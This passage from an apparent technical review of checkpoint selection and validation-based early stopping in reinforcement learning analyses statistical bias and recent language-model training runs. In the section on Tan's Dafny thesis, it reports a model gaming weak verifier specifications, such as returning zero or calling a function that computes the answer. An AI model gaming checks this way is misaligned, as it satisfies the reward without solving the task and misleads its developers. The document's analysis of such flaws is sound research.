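The same computing time halves the error. With 20 mazes, even an unlimited number of episodes would lower the error only from 0.068 to 0.067. If a generator can supply new environments without extra work, running one episode in each of 1,000 mazes is the best use of the computing time. The developer may only be able to add more episodes per task when people have to write each task by hand.

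To choose a checkpoint, the developer needs only the difference between two scores, and for that there is a cheap improvement. If every checkpoint plays the same validation mazes, a set that happens to be hard lowers all the scores together, and the shared difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one from another. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two checkpoints' success rates across mazes. If the checkpoints have equal variances and play the same mazes, then

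$$\text{Var}(V_1 - V_2) = \frac{2(1-\rho)\,\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

Using a separate set of mazes for each checkpoint corresponds to $\rho = 0$. Checkpoints from one run usually do poorly on the same mazes, so $\rho = 0.9$ is a reasonable value for illustration.

| 1,000 episodes per checkpoint | Standard error of one score | Of a difference, separate mazes | Of a difference, same mazes |
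|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mazes, 50 episodes each | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| 100 mazes, 10 episodes each | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 mazes, 1 episode each | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

Suppose that one checkpoint truly solves 62% of mazes and another 60%. With 100 mazes and 10 episodes in each, the better checkpoint scores higher about 82% of the time if both play the same mazes, and about 67% of the time if each plays its own set. In the patience example, the sixth checkpoint beat the third by 0.03. That is only 1.4 standard errors even with 100 shared mazes, so the sixth may not be the better checkpoint.

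Testing every checkpoint on the same mazes does not make the individual scores more accurate. If the 20 mazes are easier than average, every checkpoint will look better than it is. If they happen to suit one checkpoint's skills, the only way to find out is to test on more mazes.

Validation takes computing time too. Testing 20 checkpoints for 1,000 episodes each, at 200 steps per episode, takes 4 million steps, which adds 16% to a training run of 25 million steps. The developer can reduce this by scoring all checkpoints on fewer episodes and then retesting the best few on fresh validation environments, which also corrects for some of the luck in the first round.

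### Why the winning score is too high

Imagine that training has levelled off and that 20 checkpoints are all equally good, each solving exactly 60% of mazes. The developer scores each on 100 independent episodes, one in each of 100 freshly drawn mazes. The standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.049$. Some checkpoints will be lucky, and the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

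$$0.60 + 1.87 \times 0.049 \approx 0.69.$$

The developer keeps a checkpoint that solves 69% of the validation mazes but only 60% of mazes in general. Choosing it did no harm, because every alternative was equally good, but reporting 69% overstates its performance. A separate test set removes this error, because the checkpoint's luck on the validation mazes doesn't affect its results on other mazes, so its expected test score is 60%.

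The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of episodes. In every case below, the true success rate is 0.60.

| Number of equal candidates | Highest score with 100 episodes each | Highest score with 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Trying more hyperparameter settings also adds candidates. A developer who tries ten learning rates and saves 20 checkpoints for each has 200 candidates, and if each is tested on 100 episodes, the best will appear to score about 0.73. These figures assume that the chance errors in the candidates' scores are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints behave alike and usually play the same mazes, so the real inflation tends to be smaller.

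The same bias affects the study of patience by Apicella and colleagues. Their reference point $M^{*}$ is the highest test score among as many as 20,000 checkpoints, so it is partly due to luck, and no selection method could have matched it reliably. The losses in their tables are therefore somewhat too large for both methods.

A test set corrects the score of one selected agent, but a claim about a training method needs evidence from several. Patterson and colleagues distinguish an agent from an algorithm, which produces many agents that differ by chance. Checkpoint selection picks a single agent. To compare two algorithms, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure for each, including checkpoint selection, over several training runs and report the average test score of the selected agents. Reporting only the best run would reintroduce the bias that comes from picking the highest of many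 scores, this time across runs instead of checkpoints. O'Keeffe's five runs ranged from 47% to 93% on the test equations, so this bias can be large.

### Three-way splits in practice

In 2021, DeepMind built XLand, a large collection of computer-generated 3D game worlds, and used separate worlds for validation and testing. Several RL projects from 2026 also split their environments into training, validation and test sets, though most depart from the ideal procedure in some way.

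O'Keeffe split a single held-out file of 91 equations into 27 for validation (30%) and 64 for testing (70%). With only 27 equations for choosing the checkpoint, each one moves the validation score by almost four percentage points. The main result, an average of 79% over five runs, comes from the 64 test equations alone. O'Keeffe used the same kind of selection for a second group of agents, trained for longer, but scored them on all 91 equations, including those used to choose the checkpoints. If luck had inflated the validation score by nine points, as in the example of 20 equal checkpoints, the score on all 91 equations would be nearly three points too high. O'Keeffe keeps the two sets of results separate and warns against comparing them.

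Environments for language models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal are costly to build, which limits how many a developer can set aside for validation. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) began with collections of 1,376 and 2,998 tasks. For each starting model, they kept the 537 to 648 tasks that it solved in one, two or three of four attempts, because GRPO gets no training signal from a task when all attempts succeed or all fail. They trained on 90% of these tasks and chose the checkpoint with the highest success rate on the remaining 54 to 65. They used Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark, only to report final results.

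The 54 validation tasks give only a rough estimate of a checkpoint's success rate. If a checkpoint solves about half of them with one attempt each, the standard error is nearly seven percentage points. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by identifier and used the last tenth for validation. A random draw would be safer, because tasks with neighbouring identifiers may resemble each other.

One of their results shows the limits of checkpoint selection. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 15.3% of the attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before RL. After training with ordinary GRPO, its selected checkpoint solved 11.1%. Training reward also fell late in this run, so the cause may have been unstable optimisation rather than memorisation. Selection was supposed to guard against both. Either the starting model was not among the candidates, or the selected checkpoint scored better than it on the validation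 tasks despite scoring worse on the benchmark. Including the starting model takes one extra evaluation and rules out the first possibility. The second can arise by chance, or because the validation tasks came from the training collection and Terminal-Bench did not.

Chen and colleagues took the most precautions against reusing test results. For most of their tasks, they reserved 256 training tasks to choose checkpoints. But they also recorded test scores every 10 to 25 iterations to draw learning curves, and they acknowledge that this let them see test results during development. Their main tables therefore mostly report each run's final checkpoint rather than a selected one.

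For their experiments with Sokoban shown as images, they added a sealed set of 1,024 puzzles, which they used only after making all their choices. They excluded any puzzle whose starting board matched one in the training, validation or benchmark sets. They compared four training recipes, all of which continued from a partly trained model. One only trained for longer. "Replay" added practice on the agent's earlier successes, "curriculum" gave more time to puzzles that the agent sometimes failed, and the last recipe combined the two. They decided in advance to choose the recipe with the highest validation score. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

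| Recipe | Validation (256 puzzles) | Benchmark (128 puzzles) | Sealed set (1,024 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 91.0 | 89.8 | 83.4 |
| Replay | 89.8 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Curriculum | 92.6 | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| Replay and curriculum | 92.2 | 92.7 | 84.4 |

The team used the validation set to choose the curriculum, which also scored highest on the sealed set. If the team had chosen by benchmark score, it would have picked the combination and could have reported 92.7%, the highest of four noisy scores. These differences are too small to settle which recipe is better. The curriculum led by about nine puzzles on the sealed set, and each recipe had only one training run at this stage.

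All four recipes scored between five and eight points lower on the sealed set than on the benchmark, where 107 of the 128 puzzles also occurred in the training pool. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, but the sealed puzzles may also have been harder. They were unusual, because the filter had removed 4,828 of the 5,881 puzzles it examined for matching training boards. Even so, 728 of the 1,024 sealed puzzles were rotated or mirrored copies of training boards, so the set was not entirely new.

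In 14 runs on several tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the test score of the final checkpoint with that of the checkpoint selected on the validation set. The selected checkpoint scored higher in one run, the same in seven and lower in six. The largest loss was 2.3 points, or three games out of 134, so the differences could easily be due to chance. In most of these runs, the final checkpoint was already about as good as any other, so selection could add little except noise.

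Checkpoint selection looked more useful in longer training on the text version of Sokoban. After 1,000 iterations, three runs of a small model had an average success rate of 74.9% at the final checkpoint and 78.6% at the chosen one. For a model three times as large, the figures were 77.2% and 81.8%. The standard deviation between runs also fell by about half, from 11.5 to 6.2 points for the small model and from 5.2 to 2.8 for the larger one. Some of the runs probably ended on a bad checkpoint, and the validation set helped the team choose a better one. The evidence is modest because there were only three runs per model and many repeated boards in both the validation and test sets. It also covers only puzzles like those in training.

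## What has validation-based stopping shown in recent training of language models?

RL on language models often recreates the conditions in which maze agents memorised their levels. Each task needs an automatic checker, and sometimes a working copy of a software project, so many developers have only a few dozen to a few thousand tasks. A program or a second language model scores the attempts, so the developer can repeat the same tasks as often as the computing budget allows. In one project from 2026, a model made 800 attempts at each of 40 tasks. A language model starts with far more knowledge than a maze agent, but during RL its reward comes only from the tasks in the training set.

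### Repairing machine-learning code

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to repair software that trains other models. To make a task, an AI agent inserts bugs into a working repository (a project's code files), and automatic checks confirm that the program now crashes or performs worse. The model works in a terminal, where it can read, edit and run any file. For most of the training, half of its reward depended on how much of the lost performance it recovered, and half on the share of bugs it fixed, as judged by a second language model.

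A task's difficulty depends on how many hunks, or unbroken blocks of changed lines, it has. Easy tasks have 1 to 5 hunks, medium tasks 10 to 12 and hard tasks 30 to 34. Before RL, the model learned to imitate successful repairs, most of them made by stronger models. It then trained with GRPO under one of three regimes: easy tasks only, hard tasks only, or a curriculum of easy, medium and hard tasks in turn. All three used the same 40 repositories, with one task per repository at each difficulty. Each update used eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so one pass through the set took four updates.

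In all three regimes, Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out score at that regime's target difficulty. The held-out score eventually fell in every regime.

| Regime | Updates up to the chosen checkpoint | Attempts at each task by then | Held-out tasks | Held-out score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks only | 150 | 300 | 31 | Declined during 50 more updates |
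| Hard tasks only | 400 | 800 | 29 | Dropped sharply |
| Curriculum, hard stage | 72 | 144 | 29 | Declined |

The model trained for 244 updates on easier tasks before the 72 updates of the hard stage, which brought the total to 316.

The agreement between the three regimes is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score, any later scores are lower by definition. The size and persistence of the fall matter more, but Wu and colleagues show the falls only as curves, and state neither their size nor how often they scored the held-out tasks. With only 29 to 31 held-out tasks, a modest decline could be chance. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the standard error of the average would be about 0.055. Wu and colleagues describe the fall in the hard-only regime as sharp, which is hard to attribute to chance.

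They call the pattern overfitting, which fits the stable training reward through the curriculum's hard stage. They also call the late fall in the hard-only regime a collapse, which could equally come from unstable optimisation.

The held-out tasks were new bugs from repositories already used in training. The 31 easy tasks, for instance, came from 26 of the 40 repositories used in RL. The imitation stage before RL had also used other bugs from 32 of those 40. Wu and colleagues kept 37 repositories out of training entirely, but used none of them to choose RL checkpoints.

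This limits what the validation score can detect. Every bug in a repository is a departure from the same clean code, so a model that has learned what that code looks like has an advantage in fixing any of them. The held-out tasks can expose a model that has memorised particular repairs, but one that has memorised the repositories themselves would still score well. The best checkpoint for unfamiliar code may therefore have come earlier than the selected one.

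For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 22 other repositories that shared no code or data with the training set. When each repository contained one bug, the curriculum model fully repaired 16 of them, compared with 11 for the same model before RL. With ten bugs in each, it fully repaired four, while the model before RL repaired none. RL had therefore taught the model something that applied to new repositories. But the researchers tested only the chosen checkpoints. Without a later checkpoint's score for comparison, we cannot tell how much the model gained from their stopping training when they did.

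### Writing programs that a verifier can check

Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), gives figures for both the training and validation curves of a run. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it compiled but the proof failed, and 0 otherwise. The run used 618 training problems and 265 validation problems. Tan scored the model on the validation problems every five updates, with one attempt at each. Two later runs used stricter problems, 919 for training and 230 for validation.

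| Run | Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Before RL | – | 0.022 |
| | Best validation (update 430) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| | Last (update 500) | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| Stricter problems | Before RL | – | 0.003 |
| | Best validation (update 120) | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| | Last (update 150) | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Stricter problems, four attempts | Before RL | – | 0.054 |
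| | Best validation | – | 0.325 |
| | Last | – | 0.311 |

In the first run, training reward rose by 0.157 after update 430 while the validation score fell by 0.042. Tan interprets this as overfitting, and it is the pattern that early stopping is meant to catch. But the fall is not much larger than the standard error of a score on 265 problems, which is about 0.03 because most rewards were close to 0 or 1. The peak was also picked from about 100 validation scores, so luck probably raised it, perhaps by enough to account for much of the 0.042. The training figures are noisy too, because each update used only 16 problems. It is fairly safe to conclude that the last 70 updates brought no improvement on new problems, but less certain that they did any harm.

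The reward was also faulty. Tan inspected the model's answers to five validation problems throughout the run and found that it exploited weak specifications. In a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that calculated the required answer, and the model called it. The validation problems had the same weaknesses as the training problems, so exploiting them raised both scores. Update 430 was therefore the best checkpoint at satisfying the specifications, but it may not have been the best at solving the intended problems.

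For the second run, Tan used a language model to rate problems from a wider collection, and kept those whose specifications were reasonably faithful, did not give away too much of the answer and were not trivial. The validation score then fell 61% from its peak within 30 updates. Training reward more than halved over the same period, so memorisation of the training problems cannot explain the fall. Unstable optimisation is a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, keeping the checkpoint from update 120 would have avoided most of the decline.

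The third run used a larger model, which had up to four attempts at each problem and received the verifier's error messages between attempts. The scores in the table are the share of validation problems it solved within four attempts. The drop from 0.325 to 0.311 is about three problems out of 230, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tan had no separate test set in any of these runs. The thesis abstract reports 58.1% for the first run, which is the best checkpoint's score on the same problems used to select it. This selection biases the score upward. A later table gives the last checkpoint's score, 53.9%, which doesn't have that bias. Only a test on new problems could show whether the model was better at update 430 than at update 500.

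### A run in which both scores fell

Some tasks have no exact check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that grades text against a list of criteria, calling a language model separately for each one. To show that such grades can serve as a reward, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions. They split 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria, into 321 for training and 81 for validation. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Training lasted 50 updates, or five passes through the training prompts, and they scored the model on the validation prompts every five updates.

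The validation score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at update 25, then fell to 0.629 by update 45, well below where it started. This fall is too large to be luck, unlike the small decline in Tan's first run. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures for the initial gain imply that the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the 81 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.017. If the later changes varied similarly, the fall of 0.166 is nearly ten standard errors.

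But it also got worse on its training prompts, which memorisation would not cause. Its average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. Its outputs also became less varied in the later passes, which suggests that training had become unstable. One possible cause is that the updates were too large. The learning rate was about 17 times the one Wu and colleagues used with the same general fine-tuning method, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

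The example also shows why researchers should choose a selection rule before they see the results. Rao and Callison-Burch state that they had not set an early-stopping rule in advance. They trained to the end, looked at ten validation scores and reported the highest. The gain of 0.039 has a p-value of 0.032, which is not corrected for picking the best of several checkpoints on the same 81 prompts. They acknowledge this and call the figure descriptive.

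They also compared the model from update 25 with the original model in two further checks. In the first, both models wrote new answers to the same validation prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini graded them. The gain shrank to 0.023 (p = 0.24). The second used IFEval, a separate benchmark of instruction following, where the trained model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither check included a late checkpoint, so the benefit of stopping is not confirmed on separate tasks here either, although the large fall on the validation prompts makes a real benefit likely.

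### Runs with little or no fall

Training on a small task set does not always lead to a decline in held-out reward. In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write scripts that install everything a software project needs to run. They trained on 228 repositories and held out 96 whole repositories, a stricter split than BuggyMLE's. Over 15 passes through the training set (45 steps), reward rose on both sets, then rose more slowly or levelled off. The gap between the two sets stayed small, and they saw no strong overfitting.

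Kovrigin and colleagues ran this training twice, once from the original model and once from a version that had first learned to imitate scripts by a larger model. The run from the original model is the clearer test of RL, because its validation reward started near zero and had more room to rise. The improvement also carried over to new projects. On a benchmark of 420 other repositories, the original model succeeded with 32 in at least one of five attempts, and the model trained by RL alone succeeded with 77. Kovrigin and colleagues did not stop training early, so the benchmark could not confirm a gain from early stopping.

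The small gap calls for caution because the rewards in both the training and validation curves came from GPT-4.1, which read each script and predicted whether it would run and how many missing packages would remain. Running hundreds of scripts in isolated containers would have been much more expensive. If the model being trained had learned to write scripts that merely looked convincing, both curves would have risen together. The researchers did run the scripts for the other repositories, and those results make this unlikely to be the full explanation.

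*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a longer run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its accuracy on the 500 validation problems stayed at around 72%. Stopping after five passes would have saved three quarters of the computing time and produced a model about as accurate.

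Accuracy on a single attempt can hold steady or improve while other measures worsen. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), for instance, reports that average accuracy rose steadily during training while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model can stop improving even when it trains on a large task set. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Memorisation is a less obvious explanation with that many problems, and the model may instead have learned most of what it could from them.

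### Does "implicit reward overfitting" harm the model?

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that RL may overfit even when test results look satisfactory. They base this on comparing ordinary GRPO with a version that repeatedly discards most of the changes training has made to the network.

Let $\Delta W$ be the change that training has made to the weights in one layer. Like any matrix, it is a sum of simpler ones:

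$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each term $u_i v_i^T$ is a matrix of rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each term, and the strongest term comes first. Every ten steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the strongest term, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$, added it to the original weights and continued training from there. Earlier research had found that this term alone, scaled up to the size of the full change, produced nearly all the improvement in reasoning.

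Ye and colleagues ran the comparison with two models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and held out the last 1,000 questions as a test set. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In both cases, ordinary GRPO reached much higher training reward than the reduced version, but the two differed only marginally in test accuracy. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded terms served mainly to fit the training problems.

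This mismatch between training reward and test accuracy is not evidence that ordinary GRPO did harm. The paper does not report that test accuracy fell as ordinary GRPO continued, so an earlier checkpoint would not necessarily have been better. If overfitting is defined as the generalisation gap, ordinary GRPO overfit more than the reduced version. But a developer who cares about performance on new problems would have had little reason to prefer either.

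The mismatch may also have causes other than overfitting. Replacing the weights every ten steps disturbs the model, which could lower its reward in the next few batches without much effect on what it has learned. The curves also compare two different measures, average reward in training batches and accuracy on a test set. A more direct test would score the same checkpoints on training and test problems under identical conditions.

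Some of the discarded changes were useful for other tasks. When Ye and colleagues took models that had finished training and kept only the strongest term, most of the models did worse on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and safety. One Qwen model's score on a safety benchmark dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method cannot be used to improve RL.

### The cost of training past the peak

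Three of these runs have enough published figures to compare how much the model's score rose up to its best checkpoint with how much it fell afterwards. All the scores are on validation tasks.

| Run | Passes through the training tasks at the peak | Gain by the peak | Loss by the last score | Training reward after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 2.5 | 0.039 | 0.166 | Fell |
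| Tan, stricter problems, one attempt | 5.7 | 0.244 | 0.150 | Fell |
| Tan, first run | 11.3 | 0.559 | 0.042 | Rose |

Training reward also fell in the two runs with large losses, so a developer could have noticed a problem there without a validation set, although the validation scores helped to identify which checkpoint to keep. Tan's first run was the only one in which validation scores showed a problem that training reward could not, and the loss there was less than a tenth of the gain and may have been partly due to chance. BuggyMLE may contain stronger examples, but without figures for its declines they can't be compared with these.

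The number of passes does not predict when held-out scores will peak. They peaked after two and a half passes in Rao and Callison-Burch's run, but after 100 when Wu and colleagues trained only on hard tasks. In the run on MATH, accuracy had still not fallen after 20 passes. Because the tasks, models and learning rates differed so much, a fixed number of passes taken from one project is not a safe stopping rule for another.

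None of the projects in this section tested both its best checkpoint and a later one on a separate set of tasks. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with their game-playing models, and the chosen checkpoint did better only in the long Sokoban runs. The comparison takes little compute relative to training, since it requires only one extra evaluation of the last checkpoint, on tasks that weren't used to choose the best one.

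## When does a validation set mislead?

Testing the chosen checkpoint on separate tasks shows whether early stopping helped, but only for similar tasks and on the measure the developer recorded. A validation set can lead the developer to choose the wrong checkpoint in four ways. Its environments may resemble the training environments more than those the agent will later face. It may measure the wrong quantity. The developer may act on its results too early. Finally, the set may not be independent, because it has been used repeatedly or contains near-copies of training environments.

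### Validation environments that are too much like training

An agent can improve at unseen tasks in its training domain (a family of environments that share rules and an interface) while getting worse in other domains. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using language-model agents in four text-based domains. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request, in ALFWorld it does household chores, in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target.

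They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one domain for 150 steps and tested it in all four. Before RL, the model had learned to imitate episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, because without this it solved almost no SciWorld tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last four checkpoints.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
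| After RL in ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| After RL in WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| After RL in Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| After RL in SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in its own domain and got worse in the other three. A model's score in its own domain comes from tasks held out of training, as an ordinary validation score would. The ALFWorld model's score in its own domain almost quadrupled, while its success in SciWorld fell by nearly half. Liu and colleagues also tried a second starting model, which had trained briefly by RL in WebShop and had not seen the demonstrations. Four of its six scores in other domains fell, and two rose slightly.

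Longer training mostly increased the losses outside the training environment. When the SciWorld run continued from step 150 to step 240, the gain in SciWorld rose from 20 to about 41 points, but all three other scores fell further. A developer validating on SciWorld tasks would have kept the later checkpoint.

In-domain validation can also lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. Liu and colleagues repeated the Sokoban training without letting the model reason step by step before each move. Success rose from 49.8% to 74.8% in Sokoban, but fell from 20.0% to 9.2% in ALFWorld, from 34.0% to 25.8% in WebShop and from 13.0% to 7.8% in SciWorld.

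#### Which training domains did least damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training domain that predict how well an agent keeps its skills in other domains, and settled on two. "State information richness" is the number of characters of text the agent must process at each step. "Planning complexity" is the average episode length, with failed episodes counted as 50 steps, the maximum.

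| Training domain | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Average change in the other three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

The two domains that did the least damage are high on both measures, while WebShop has short episodes and ALFWorld has short observations. Similarity between domains mattered less than one might expect. ALFWorld and SciWorld have similar tasks, but training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did.

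Four domains are too few to establish a rule about two properties, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. ALFWorld episodes are only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's, so the case against ALFWorld depends mostly on its short observations.

They tested that part directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes. An ALFWorld observation might mention that the wall is blue, or describe a monitor showing a random shopping page. The task, the possible actions and the rewards stayed the same. Across both starting models and three training domains, success in unseen domains rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and did not change in one. The largest gains were close to ten points, and success in the training domain never dropped by more than four points.

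The experiment supports the claim that richer observations help, although the added text may simply act as noise that makes the training tasks harder to memorise. The added text reduced the damage but did not remove it, and only one of the 15 scores was higher than the starting model's.

#### A study with smaller losses

Training in one domain can also improve performance in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models in one of five domains at a time: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in its training domain and 3.3 points in the others, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 and 3.4. Scores in unseen domains rose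 in 28 of 40 cases and fell in 12.

The two studies' results conflict even where they used the same pair of domains. After training in ALFWorld, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 30.5 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but rose from 28.6 to 34.3 for Xi and colleagues' larger model. The different starting points may explain this. Liu and colleagues' models had already been trained in WebShop, so later training could erode what they had learned there. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which had more to gain from training in any text environment.

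The average also hides some large losses. After training in BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step and WebShop does not. That can't be the whole explanation, because TextCraft and ALFWorld also lack such a list, and the same agent improved in both.

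Training in several domains gave better results overall. When the larger model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. But training in TextCraft and then in BabyAI gave a WebShop score of 23.0, compared with 38.3 after training in TextCraft alone.

### Which domain should the validation set come from?

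If the agent will face a domain shift, the developer can validate on held-out environments from the training domains or on a domain kept out of training entirely. The best evidence on this choice comes from supervised learning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing a model on seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. The accuracies below are for models trained in the ordinary way and tested on a domain they had not trained on.

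| Where the validation data come from | What the method assumes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A held-back part of each training domain | The test domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | All the domains are draws from one wider population | 63.8% |
| The test domain itself | The developer already has labelled data from it | 68.9% |

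Leaving out one domain at a time did worst, even though it seems to better imitate meeting a new domain. About four fifths of the gap between it and the first method comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial collection in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. The method also judges settings by models trained on one fewer domain. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids retraining for each left-out domain by using one fixed validation domain, different from both the training and the test domains. This assumes that a model which does well in one unfamiliar domain will also do well in another.

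Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, show when a separate domain is useful. They predicted deaths in intensive care, with American regions as the domains, and added a misleading clue to each patient's record. The clue was the patient's true outcome, reversed for some patients. On average, it was wrong for 10% of patients in the training regions, 50% in the validation region and 90% in the test region. A model that relied on the clue would therefore do very well in training and fail badly in the test region.

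The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. Models chosen on held-back patients from the training regions scored 0.305, compared with 0.678 for models chosen on the validation region. When 30% of the training entries were wrong, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.694 and 0.697. Choosing on the training domains was slightly better, by 0.008 to 0.021, on the original records and on two chest X-ray tasks.

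A separate validation domain therefore helps most when the training domains share a strong cue that will fail later and the validation domain lacks that cue. The researchers built their validation region to meet this condition, but a developer can't count on having one that does. Someone who had validated the BabyAI agent on TextCraft would have seen a gain of 5.6 points and missed the loss of 18.3 points in WebShop.

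A sensible approach for RL is to score the agent separately on held-out environments from the training domains and in each of several outside domains. The outside domains should differ from the training domains in the ways that later use will, such as having longer tasks or a different interface. The developer should look at each score as well as the average. The final test then needs another domain that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

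### A score that measures the wrong quantity

Even with the right environments, the best checkpoint depends on what the developer counts as success. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt solves problem $i$ of $N$. Pass@1 is the average chance of success in a single attempt, and Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

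Pass@1 matters when a user will read only one answer, while pass@k matters when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out a correct answer from many.

Pass@1 and Pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a checkpoint solves one problem with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.02. Its Pass@1 is 0.31, and its Pass@256 is above 0.99, because at least one of 256 attempts almost always solves even the harder problem. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0, Pass@1 rises to 0.35 while Pass@256 falls to 0.50.

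Similarly, single-attempt validation accuracy did not reflect the harm from extra passes in the run on MATH from the previous section. It stayed level from the fifth pass to the twentieth. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also reports averages over two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. Over those 15 passes, Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while Pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7%.

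The explanation is that the model increasingly trained on problems it could already solve. The share of training problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% over the run. If the model has even a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem, Pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so more practice on that problem can't raise the score. The extra practice does concentrate the model on the kinds of answer it already favours. After training, the model could solve some problems that the original model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the original had solved.

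The researchers also stopped training at three different points with one method, which gives extra weight to penalties for wrong answers. Each cell shows Pass@1, then Pass@256, in percent.

| Passes through the training set | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
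| 10 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
| 20 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |

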